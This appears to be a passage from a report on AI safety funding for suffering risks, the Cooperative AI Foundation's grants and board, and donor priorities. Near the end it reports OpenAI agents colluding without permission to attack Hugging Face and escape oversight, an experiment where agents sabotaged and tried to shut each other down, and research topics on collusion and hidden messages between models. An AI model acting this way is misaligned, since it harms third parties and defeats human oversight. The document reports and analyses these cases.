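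### Training that might produce spite

A spiteful agent will accept a loss to itself to make others worse off. The center has studied whether AI systems could learn spite from constant-sum games such as chess, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss.

Suppose two AI systems repeatedly divide 10 points, and training rewards each for the points it gets. A system that wants to maximize its own points will behave the same as one that wants to minimize its opponent's, because 7 points for one always means 3 for the other. Developers therefore can't tell from the rewards which goal a system has learned.

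The difference appears only in other situations, such as a choice between an option that gives both players 5 points and one that gives the system 4 and its opponent nothing. A merely selfish system takes the 5, while one that learned to maximise its lead takes the 4. If the second system had real power, it might carry out threats that a selfish one would abandon as too harmful to itself.

In its 2025 review, the center said it had investigated whether trial-and-error training on such games leads to spite more generally, after first considering how the goals a model forms early in training affect its later behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, helped pay for the work. The center described the work as not yet published, and the results do not appear to be in its summer 2026 update or its list of research,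 so it is unknown whether the training made models spiteful.

The answer would matter to the center either way, since competitive games are a natural way to train AI systems to negotiate, and developers could add games in which both sides can win. A donor focused on preventing AI takeover would have less use for it, because they would consider a takeover a failure whether the AI system was spiteful or merely selfish. The research would help such a donor mainly if spite also made a takeover more likely, for example because a system valued defeating people for its own sake.

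## The Cooperative AI Foundation and the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on spite, is a British charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. Macroscopic Ventures committed $15 million to the foundation in 2021 and $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. These are Macroscopic's two largest known commitments, but neither the foundation nor the laboratory describes its purpose as reducing suffering.

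### A field named after its goal

The idea for the field of cooperative AI came from AI researchers, not from the charities that work on suffering risks. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed research to help people and machines find ways to make everyone involved better off. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford University, and his seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They preferred the word "cooperative" to labels such as "game theory" or "multi-agent AI" because it describes the purpose of the research.

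Their paper covers four abilities that cooperation requires. Self-driving cars need all of them:

- Understanding others, such as noticing that a pedestrian is looking at a phone and may not have seen the car.
- Communication, such as warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
- Commitment, such as a promise to keep moving across a lane if another car makes room.
- Institutions, such as road charges that reduce congestion for everyone.

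Much of the earlier research had looked at agents that share a single goal. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more work on agents whose interests partly conflict, where trust, deception and broken promises matter. Threats and wars also arise between such agents, so the new field overlapped with what s-risk researchers were already studying.

They also warned that cooperation can do harm. Companies that cooperate to fix prices hurt their customers. An agent that understands its partner well also knows its partner's weaknesses. And cooperation often depends on coercion. Contracts, for example, work partly because courts can punish whoever breaks them.

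Dafoe and five co-authors then presented the idea to a wider audience in *Cooperative AI*, a commentary that *Nature* published on 4 May 2021. They argued that scientists should treat artificial intelligence as deeply social. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the commentary also announced the new foundation and its $15 million.

### The board

The foundation named five prospective trustees in 2021. Three of them had co-written the *Nature* commentary, and a fourth co-author, Thore Graepel, joined the board later.

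| Trustee | Position | On the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Researcher at Google DeepMind | Named in 2021, chair until May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University | Named in 2021, chair since May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Named in 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Named in 2021, left in March 2025 |
| Ruairi Donnelly | Co-founder of Macroscopic Ventures | Named in 2021, left in June 2025 |
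| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador | Joined in May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures | Joined in June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Researcher at Google DeepMind | Joined in October 2025 |

Clifton joined the board on the day Donnelly left, so the founding donor still has an employee on it. The foundation's website lists six current trustees, while the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists five. One of the lists may be out of date.

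### How the foundation chooses research

Like many donors in effective altruism, the Cooperative AI Foundation judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Research is important if it is likely to make advanced AI better at cooperating, even if other academics find it dull. It is neglected if nobody else would do it. If five laboratories are already building the same negotiating program, for example, a sixth adds little. It is tractable if researchers can expect to make progress.

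The foundation also wants "differential progress", which means improving generally beneficial abilities faster than those that can also be used for deception or coercion. It gives commitment as an example of the second kind, because an AI system that can bind itself to an agreement can also bind itself to a threat.

Suppose two companies' AI systems pump water from the same underground reservoir. If both pump moderately, each company earns 3. If both pump heavily, each earns 1. If only one pumps heavily, its company earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each system earns more for its company by pumping heavily, whatever the other does, so both pump heavily and each company earns 1.

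Now suppose the first system can bind itself to a rule that the second can check. The rule is to pump moderately if the second system does, and heavily otherwise. The second company then earns 3 if its system pumps moderately and 1 if it pumps heavily, so the system pumps moderately and both companies earn 3.

But the first system could instead commit to pumping heavily unless the second pumps moderately and pays it 1.5. The second company would keep 1.5 if it paid and earn 1 if it refused, so it would pay, and the first would earn 4.5. If the second system had already committed never to pay, both companies would again earn 1.

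Research that made every kind of commitment easier would help with both the promise and the threat. A tool that enforced only agreements signed by both companies would help more with the promise, because neither system could use it on its own to bind itself to a demand. The foundation's principle would favour research on such a tool.

Real projects are harder to sort. Dafoe and colleagues had argued that coercion and cooperation are difficult to separate. A researcher who makes agreements between AI systems more reliable also can't control who uses the method. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor, roughly $65,000, to develop ways of measuring the coercive abilities of AI systems. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether a project improves cooperation faster than coercion.

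At the Cooperative AI Foundation, a committee that includes outside advisers recommends grants, and the trustees decide on any above £50,000. In 2024 the foundation received just over 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). It ended the year with reserves of £2.7 million, about 18 times the minimum it aims to hold, so it probably lacked suitable proposals, not money. It responded by describing more precisely what it wanted, asking only the best applicants for a full proposal, and opening a separate track for early-career researchers.

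### What the grants paid for

By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed twelve grants totaling about $3.1 million. The typical grant was close to £150,000, more than sixteen times the typical research grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund. Four of the twelve show the range of results so far.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $134,175 | A contest to build agents that cooperate with unfamiliar partners | 672 submissions from 117 teams |
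| University of Oxford | £166,370 | A first postdoctoral researcher for Jakob Foerster's new laboratory | The laboratory hired Christian Schroeder de Witt |
| University College London | £10,000 | Agents that influence how their opponents learn | Tests against new opponents and in more complex games |
| University of Bonn | €172,000 | When agents learn to cooperate although nobody designed them to | An article due to appear in the journal *PNAS* |

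The London project was on opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats its opponent's behaviour as fixed, but a shaping agent chooses moves that will teach the opponent to behave differently. In the reservoir example, a shaping agent might pump moderately if the other system had just done so and heavily if not, until the other system learned that it did better by holding back. The technique could also teach an opponent to give in to demands, so it raises the same problem as commitments.

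In 2024 the foundation ran a second contest, in which participants built agents that use language models to act in simulated worlds resembling tabletop role-playing games. It attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions, 15 of which did better than the strongest agent the organisers had provided for comparison. The main goal was to build a community of researchers, and the number of participants is some evidence that it succeeded. Nobody has shown that either contest made the AI systems people use more cooperative.

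The larger grants went to American universities. Stanford received $500,000 to study how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. The University of Washington and Berkeley received $450,000 to measure negotiation, deception and moral reasoning in language models. Michael Wellman's group at Michigan received $347,424 to measure how cooperative new AI agents are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund had already made its largest grant to the same group.

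The foundation also offers doctoral fellowships. It received 150 applications for the first round in autumn 2024 and offered 16 places, eight with full funding and eight with other benefits. It spent £278,142 on the fellowships that year, or about £35,000 for each fully funded student if all the money went to them. It announced another group of fellows in February 2026.

In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation said that many projects had not finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term effects. That is reasonable for grants that began in 2023 or 2024. It is less convincing for the Oxford grant, which ended in 2023, although funding a single researcher's salary rarely has a measurable effect.

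### Who pays for the foundation

Macroscopic Ventures still provided nearly all of the foundation's income in 2024. It paid $3.0 million that year as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that payment was almost all of the £2.36 million the foundation received in grants. The $11.4 million is probably the rest of the original $15 million, not new money, because the foundation still listed its backing as $15 million in 2026.

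The foundation has spent this money slowly. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, it spent about £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024. The total is roughly $5.2 million, about a third of the commitment.

Other donors joined the foundation in June 2026, when its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm also supports the programme. It is unclear how much each partner will pay, so the $10 million can't simply be added to the foundation's own funds.

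Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the company spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. DeepMind's interest in interacting agents is partly commercial, since customers will not trust agents that cheat each other or fail together. The founding donor has no commercial motive, but the same research may serve both the donor and the company.

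### Vincent Conitzer's laboratory

The foundation's first major grant, $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, or FOCAL, at Carnegie Mellon. In September 2021, Macroscopic Ventures committed a further $3 million directly to the lab. The foundation's money also came from Macroscopic Ventures, so one donor effectively provided all $3.5 million. Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced that Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, would lead the lab.

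Conitzer was already close to the research that s-risk donors support. Earlier in 2021, he and Caspar Oesterheld, who later also worked at Carnegie Mellon, had published their paper on safe Pareto improvements.

The laboratory develops game theory for AI agents. Conitzer argues on his Future of Life Institute profile that designers can make such agents fundamentally unlike people, which could prevent some failures of cooperation in new ways. But researchers can then no longer rely on many of their intuitions about rational choice.

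One difference is that an AI agent can be copied and tested. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). A customer could, for example, let an AI agent invest $100. If the agent is honest, the customer and the agent's owner each gain $10. If it steals the money, the owner gains $100 and the customer loses $100. A customer who knows nothing about the agent will keep her money, and nobody gains.

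If the customer can first run a copy of the agent for $1, she can see what it would do and refuse to deal with it if it would steal. The agent then does better by being honest, provided that customers run the test often enough. But the three researchers also found games in which being able to simulate an opponent leaves both players worse off. More transparency between AI systems therefore does not always help, and developers would have to know which kind of situation their systems will face.

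The laboratory has also run workshops, an online seminar series and a visitor programme, and it taught a course on the foundations of cooperative AI in spring 2025, according to FOCAL. Its papers are mostly theoretical. They help establish what is possible, but an AI company would have to do much more work before using them in a product. Neither donor appears to have published an assessment of what the $3.5 million achieved.

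### The report on multi-agent risks

The foundation's best-known publication has 44 authors from about 30 institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but still fail to work together. For example, two rescue robots might both search the same building while nobody searches the one next door.
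- **Conflict** happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two countries' military systems might each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack.
- **Collusion** happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. They don't claim the list is complete or the factors never overlap. The examples in this table are illustrative.

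| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide or misreport them | A negotiating agent conceals how badly its owner needs a deal |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through connected agents | Hundreds of agents repeat an error from one agent's summary |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Companies keep the agent that bullies suppliers because it earns the most |
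| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other create feedback loops | Two trading agents keep selling because the other one is selling |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they make dangerous threats | Two agents abandon a good deal because neither can prove it will pay |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together develop new abilities or goals | A research agent and a purchasing agent together could make a poison that neither could make alone |
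| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | Thousands of agents run personalised scams at the same time |

The report cites an experiment on collusion in which the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices for competing companies in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to charge high prices and typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If competition gave each company a profit of 100 and a cartel gave it 150, the programs would have earned between 135 and 145.

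The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds, and then both gradually raised them again. Every program served its owner, so testing each one separately for this would have found nothing wrong. The market was much simpler than a real one, and the programs needed a great many rounds to learn, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

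The foundation presented a draft of the report to the officials and experts writing the European Union's code of practice for AI, and says that later drafts of the code included most of the foundation's proposed additions on multi-agent risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the report's seven risk factors in describing the dangers of interacting agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the 2026 funding call also relies on the report to argue that making individual models safe is not enough.

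### From suffering to cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's stated mission is to fund work that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, "for the benefit of all". Macroscopic Ventures, the donor, gives priority to dangers that could lead to large-scale suffering, but it too used broader language in its public statement about the $15 million, where it said only that it wanted to improve "the quality of life of future generations".

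This change of language followed Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, which was meant to encourage s-risk researchers to emphasise goals that others share. Cooperation is one such goal. But Dafoe and his colleagues at DeepMind had begun their paper in August 2019 and chose the name for their own reasons. The donor seems to have supported an existing idea that suited its aims. No document shows that anyone invented the language of cooperation to hide a concern about suffering.

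The broader language probably helped the foundation attract support. A senior Microsoft scientist, a former Taiwanese minister and two DeepMind researchers have joined its board, and it received hundreds of applications in a year. Google or a British government agency would probably have been less willing to support a programme on the suffering of digital minds. Donors who care about suffering can still benefit from this, because research on preventing wars between AI systems is useful whatever the reason for funding it.

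The drawback is that much of the money goes to work only distantly connected to extreme suffering. Of the twelve grants listed in 2024, only those to FOCAL and to Washington and Berkeley have descriptions that mention catastrophic failures or coercion. Together these two grants came to $950,000, about 30 per cent of the total. Harvard received $233,264 to study how an AI system could serve a whole group of people, for example by letting them vote. That research may be valuable, but a donor who wanted only to prevent the worst futures would be unlikely to choose it.

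The multi-agent report shows a similar pattern. Hammond and colleagues include extortion among the forms of conflict and threats among the dangers of commitment. Their list of ethical issues includes unfairness, loss of privacy and unclear responsibility, but not the welfare of digital minds.

Improving cooperation also does not necessarily reduce suffering. Two companies whose AI systems cooperate perfectly could run a huge workforce of suffering digital minds together. Both companies would be better off, so the cooperation would be a success by the standard of their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues recognised that cooperation can harm people outside the group, and "the benefit of all" could include digital minds. But a grantmaker who does not deliberately consider the welfare of digital minds may rate a project that raises two companies' profits as highly as one that prevents a threat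 against such minds.

The foundation's trustees still want to "avoid the worst cooperation failures involving AI", and the foundation helped pay for the research on spite. In July 2026 it published a post on its *Blog* about designing competitions without spiteful incentives. Macroscopic Ventures also funded FOCAL and the Center on Long-Term Risk directly, so the foundation was not its only means of supporting work on threats.

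The Cooperative AI Foundation's direction could still change. Its advertisement for a first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than the foundation had expected, and that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to evolve. The advertisement also asked candidates to build "a diversified funding base". *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, would take the job in October 2026. If she finds new donors, the foundation will depend less on Macroscopic Ventures, but it will also have more supporters with no particular interest in suffering risks.

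## How much money this is beside takeover-focused funding

In 2025, groups that aim to reduce suffering risks received about $2 million to $3 million, roughly half of one per cent of what donors gave for AI safety. Including cooperative AI, multi-agent safety and AI welfare raises the total to about $6 million to $14 million, or 1 to 3 per cent. This broader estimate is partly guesswork, because few donors publish what they spend on these subjects.

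### What donors gave for AI safety in 2025

No donor appears to publish a total for takeover-focused funding alone. The available totals cover AI safety as a whole, which includes grants with other aims. For example, around early 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $240,597 for work on chip export controls and $70,000 to improve a mathematics test for AI models. Takeover-focused funding is therefore somewhat smaller than the totals below.

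Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), up from $168 million in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It reports biosecurity separately and does not say whether the total includes AI policy. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors on the EA Forum, puts the 2025 figure at $400 million, based on 226 public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Policy grants may explain some of the difference.

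The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million for 89 organisations, some of which do not work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29.4 million. This is the midpoint between $28.2 million, which counts only groups that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, which also counts all the money for groups with mixed work. About $9.7 million of the fund's total is matching pledges, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if the recipients raise money elsewhere.

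The other figures in this table come from the bulletin.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million or $400 million | Its own total, or the bulletin's count of public grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Money that this adviser to wealthy donors directed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million or $35 million | AI only, or all subjects |
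| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | All its grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | One programme for basic research on AI safety |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10 million | Yearly average of $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | $6 million | An open platform for small grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | A rough guess, since the fund has not reported its payouts for a long time |
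| Total | $499 million to $554 million | |

The total leaves out government money, what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and some smaller donors. It may also count some grants twice, since the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund.

Coefficient Giving reports commitments, which can cover several years. Its recent $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for instance, pays about $23 million a year for three years. A fast-growing donor pays out less in a year than it commits, so comparing its commitments with a small charity's yearly budget makes the charity's share look slightly smaller than it is.

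### The narrow estimate

The narrow estimate covers money given with the stated aim of reducing suffering risks. Donors rarely state an aim that specific for a single grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, recommended $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk as "general support". Counting money for groups that state this aim themselves is more practical.

The grants with published amounts add up to about $208,000, or 0.04 per cent of the total. They are the $200,000 and the three small awards that the center's own fund made from January 2025 to March 2026. This sum leaves out most of the money, because Macroscopic Ventures does not appear to publish the size of its grants to the center.

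The center's budget is a better guide. For 2025, it planned to spend £1.5 million and raise £1.97 million, or about $2.0 million and $2.6 million at $1.30 to the pound. That income includes the $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding it would count it twice. Smaller groups, such as the Center for Reducing Suffering, might add as much as $0.4 million, but that figure is a guess. The narrow total is therefore $2.0 million to $3.0 million.

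The smallest possible share combines the low estimate with the high total, and the largest does the opposite:

- 2.0 ÷ 554 = 0.36 per cent
- 3.0 ÷ 499 = 0.60 per cent

Even if only half of all AI safety funding was takeover-focused, donors gave at least $80 to prevent takeover for every dollar they gave to reduce suffering risks.

The center received a similar share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI money, 0.7 per cent. The six evaluators in the fund's main group recommended nothing for the center. Three evaluators who focused on freedom recommended $83,000, and the other $117,000 came from a calculation that averages the preferences of all twelve evaluators.

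### The broad estimate

The broad estimate adds cooperative AI, multi-agent safety and AI welfare. Where possible, it counts money at the organisation that spends it, to avoid counting a grant from Macroscopic Ventures to the Cooperative AI Foundation twice.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow estimate | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $2.2 million | $3.1 million |
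| Carnegie Mellon laboratory | $0 | $0.6 million |
| Foresight Institute, multi-agent grants | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, related groups | $0 | $0.9 million |
| AI welfare | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Overlap removed | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million |
| Total | $6.2 million | $13.9 million |

This is between 1.1 per cent (6.2 ÷ 554) and 2.8 per cent (13.9 ÷ 499) of AI safety funding.

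The Charity Commission lists the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 spending as £1.73 million and its income as £2.37 million. In 2025, the foundation granted the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $38,000) to study how interacting AI agents could threaten international peace. The foundation said in July 2025 that it had made four other grants that year that it had not yet published.

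The foundation gave £74,344 to Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how AI agents acquire goals such as spite. The table subtracts about $0.1 million because that grant is in both organisations' budgets. The foundation's spending already includes its $500,000 grant to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, so the laboratory's row covers only the separate $3 million from Macroscopic Ventures. The low figure is zero because Macroscopic committed the money in 2021, and the high figure is calculated as if the laboratory spends it evenly over five years.

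Three groups on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list may belong in the broad estimate: the Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group with $706,000, Compassion in Machine Learning with $83,000 and Modeling Cooperation with $66,000. The fund describes each grant as general support, so the low estimate excludes all three. Nearly half of this money depends on matching donations.

The amount going to AI welfare is the least certain. Macroscopic Ventures, Longview Philanthropy and The Navigation Fund offer joint funding for research and public education on whether AI systems could be conscious (Longview Philanthropy, *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*). Longview also runs its own fund for research on signs of consciousness, legal frameworks for digital minds and advice to AI companies (Longview Philanthropy, *Digital Sentience Fund*). None of the three funders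 appears to have published a yearly total.

Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund* reproduces an appeal from Longview that mentions about $2.5 million in vetted projects that still needed money. That figure measures unmet need, not donations, but it suggests that a few million dollars a year would be a lot for this field. The range of $1 million to $5 million is a guess based on that figure. It excludes the $6 million endowment at New York University because the donors gave it in 2024.

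### Where the $30 million from Macroscopic Ventures belongs

Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in 2025, more than twice the high end of the broad estimate. If all of it counted, the share would be much larger.

Only part of the money belongs in the narrow estimate, because Macroscopic also supports fields such as cooperative AI and AI welfare, where most researchers do not describe their aim as reducing suffering risks. Some of it does not belong in the broad estimate either, since Macroscopic's work on AI misuse, for example, may include ordinary information security. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and to "reason & democracy". It does not appear to have published a breakdown, so it is unclear whether the $30 million includes those grants.

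The broad estimate already includes part of the $30 million, because it counts the budgets of the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation. The rest could include large grants for AI welfare or conflict research that neither Macroscopic nor the recipients have announced, which would make the broad estimate too low.

Even adding the full $30 million to the high estimate, without removing any overlap, brings it to $43.9 million, or 8.8 per cent of the low total for AI safety. That sum counts some money twice and includes grants on unrelated subjects, so the real share must be well below 8.8 per cent unless other donors gave far more than the table allows.

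### A smaller share in 2026

Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, would fund the Center on Long-Term Risk for about 80 years at its 2025 budget.

The bulletin also forecasts about $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures. Including the smaller donors with a 2026 figure in the bulletin, the total is about $1.8 billion. This total is a weaker basis for comparison than the 2025 one because the OpenAI Foundation's money also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic's includes investments.

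If suffering-risk groups again received $2 million to $3 million, their share would fall to between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. They would need more than three times as much money to keep the share they had in 2025. The center's public plans are for much less, and its latest appeal asked for $400,000.

### Multi-agent research paid for by other donors

Several donors with no particular interest in suffering risks pay for research on groups of AI systems. According to its *Secure AI Grant*, Foresight Institute gives $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas, including multi-agent security. In that area, it wants projects that prevent collusion, help groups coordinate or make AI agents more helpful to others. The broad estimate assumes that a quarter of the money goes to this area, though the real share could be quite different. Foresight also says it is changing the programme's focus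 and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

Open Philanthropy planned in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, with money for substantially more if it received enough good applications. None of the 21 research areas in the request covers bargaining, cooperation or conflict between AI systems.

The closest areas concern AI systems working together against people. One covers tests of whether misaligned AI systems could collude to escape human oversight, and another covers hidden meanings that copies of a language model might put into messages to each other. Open Philanthropy marked both as favourite topics, but neither would have covered research on how two companies' AI systems could avoid a damaging standoff.

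Such a researcher might have applied under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", but Open Philanthropy set a high bar for that area. It said it would also fund some work outside the 21 areas. It described the list as biased towards subjects its evaluators already knew, so leaving out conflict between AI systems does not show that it considered the subject unimportant.

Support from other donors grew in 2026. In June, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners announced a $10 million funding call, which could pay for ten projects at the $1 million maximum or about 33 at $300,000 each. Since projects last one to two years, the call could provide $5 million or more a year, compared with a low estimate of $4.2 million for the combined spending of the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

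Google DeepMind describes four priorities for the call:

- Realistic test environments, such as simulated markets.
- The behaviour of large networks of agents.
- Systems for identity, reputation and commitment.
- Ways to monitor and control groups of agents.

Research on commitments is the closest of these to the problem of threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation says applicants must also explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they want to study. This may favour work on rare disasters over everyday failures, since companies already have a reason to stop their agents from making mistakes that annoy customers.

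ARIA, the British government agency that helps to fund the call, has a wider programme called Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents make secure contracts with each other. The Australian government has also paid for work in this area. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers the country's industry department a framework for using AI agents across organisations. If a hospital's purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's sales agent, for example, neither organisation controls both agents, so neither can prevent every failure alone.

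### After the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together, without permission, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not in conflict with each other.

No major AI safety donor appears to have announced a change in priorities because of the incident. Coefficient Giving's spending rose sharply in the following month, but it attributes its growth to evidence that powerful AI may arrive sooner and to the likely entry of new donors. It mentions the incident only in connection with a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate it. Coefficient had already doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025.

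The funders announced the joint call for multi-agent research on 11 June, so it cannot be a response to the incident. The deadline was 8 August, three days after OpenAI's researchers described the agents' coordination at a security conference. Some applicants may have written about the incident, but the funders had already chosen the topics.

The Cooperative AI Foundation responded with analysis, including a memo on governing multi-agent AI, but by 9 September its blog had announced no new funding call since June. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents which behave acceptably alone may behave badly in groups, and that companies' published safety tests rarely measure this. He also says the foundation wants to hire experienced researchers and mentor junior ones.

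Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action to understand the attack and prevent others like it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* (2026).

The incident gives donors who worry about takeover a reason to fund work on collusion, since the agents escaped human oversight by working together. It gives them less reason to fund research on conflict, and might make some cooperation research look dangerous, because a method that lets AI agents trust each other's promises could also help them plan an attack on their owners.

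Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents slightly different instructions for the same software project, such as converting the code into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some used sabotage. Their dispute was trivial and nobody suffered, so the experiment is weak evidence about extortion between powerful AI systems. But it resembles the conflicts that s-risk donors fear more closely than the July attack does, because the agents in that attack were on the same side.

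## Why the share stayed small: six explanations tested

Groups that aim to reduce suffering risks receive about 0.5% of AI safety money. The public record fits a shortage of people and projects better than a shortage of willing donors, because the donor closest to these groups has far more money than the groups request. Donors' values and beliefs probably matter too, but nobody has measured them well.

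Six explanations are worth testing, and several could be true at once:

- Few donors count suffering more heavily than happiness.
- Donors think s-risks are much less likely than AI takeover.
- Good projects are hard to identify and may backfire.
- Work against takeover already reduces s-risks.
- Funders fear for their reputation.
- The field began with few donors, researchers and projects.

### Counting suffering more heavily

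Donors who count happiness and suffering equally can still fund work on s-risks, but they have less reason to put it first. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to persuade friends in effective altruism not to give suffering extra weight, raising a different objection to each version of the view.

| Version | How it treats happiness | Ord's objection |
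|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Happiness counts for nothing | It would not matter if a paradise shrank to a world of dull music and potatoes |
| Lexical | No amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | It would ruin the paradise to prevent one pinprick |
| Lexical threshold | Some suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh | Somewhere on the scale, a tiny step must make things infinitely worse |
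| Weak | Suffering counts more, at some exchange rate | It opposes bargains that benefit everyone |

The objection to the threshold view works by small steps. Suppose pains run from a pinprick to agony in 100 steps, and each step at most doubles how bad the pain is. Agony is then at most 2^100 times as bad as a pinprick. Because that number is finite, enough happiness could outweigh agony if it can outweigh a pinprick. A defender of the threshold view has to say at which step the badness becomes infinite, or hold that there is a limit to how much value happiness can add. Ord finds these options unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting one.

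His main argument applies to every version. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. A person who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness values the trade at 10 − 50 = −40 and must oppose it, although it would improve every life.

A defender can answer that people in Ord's example accept pain for the sake of their own later pleasure, which does not justify tormenting one person to please another. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired negative utilitarianism, drew the same distinction in a passage that Ord quotes. The victims of an s-risk would usually not be the people who enjoy the rest of the future, so Ord's example does not settle their case. At least one academic philosopher has since argued for a threshold view of this kind, in which no amount of happiness for others can make up for a sufficiently miserable life.

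Knutsson complains that Ord made strong claims without citing published work that disputes them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* describes the essay as apparently influential and often cited. If so, it may have discouraged some donors, but no major funder appears to have given it as a reason not to give. Ord also accepts that people who count happiness and suffering equally will often do more good by relieving suffering. A donor who agreed with the whole essay could still fund the Center on Long-Term Risk because so few others do.

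### What surveys reveal about these values

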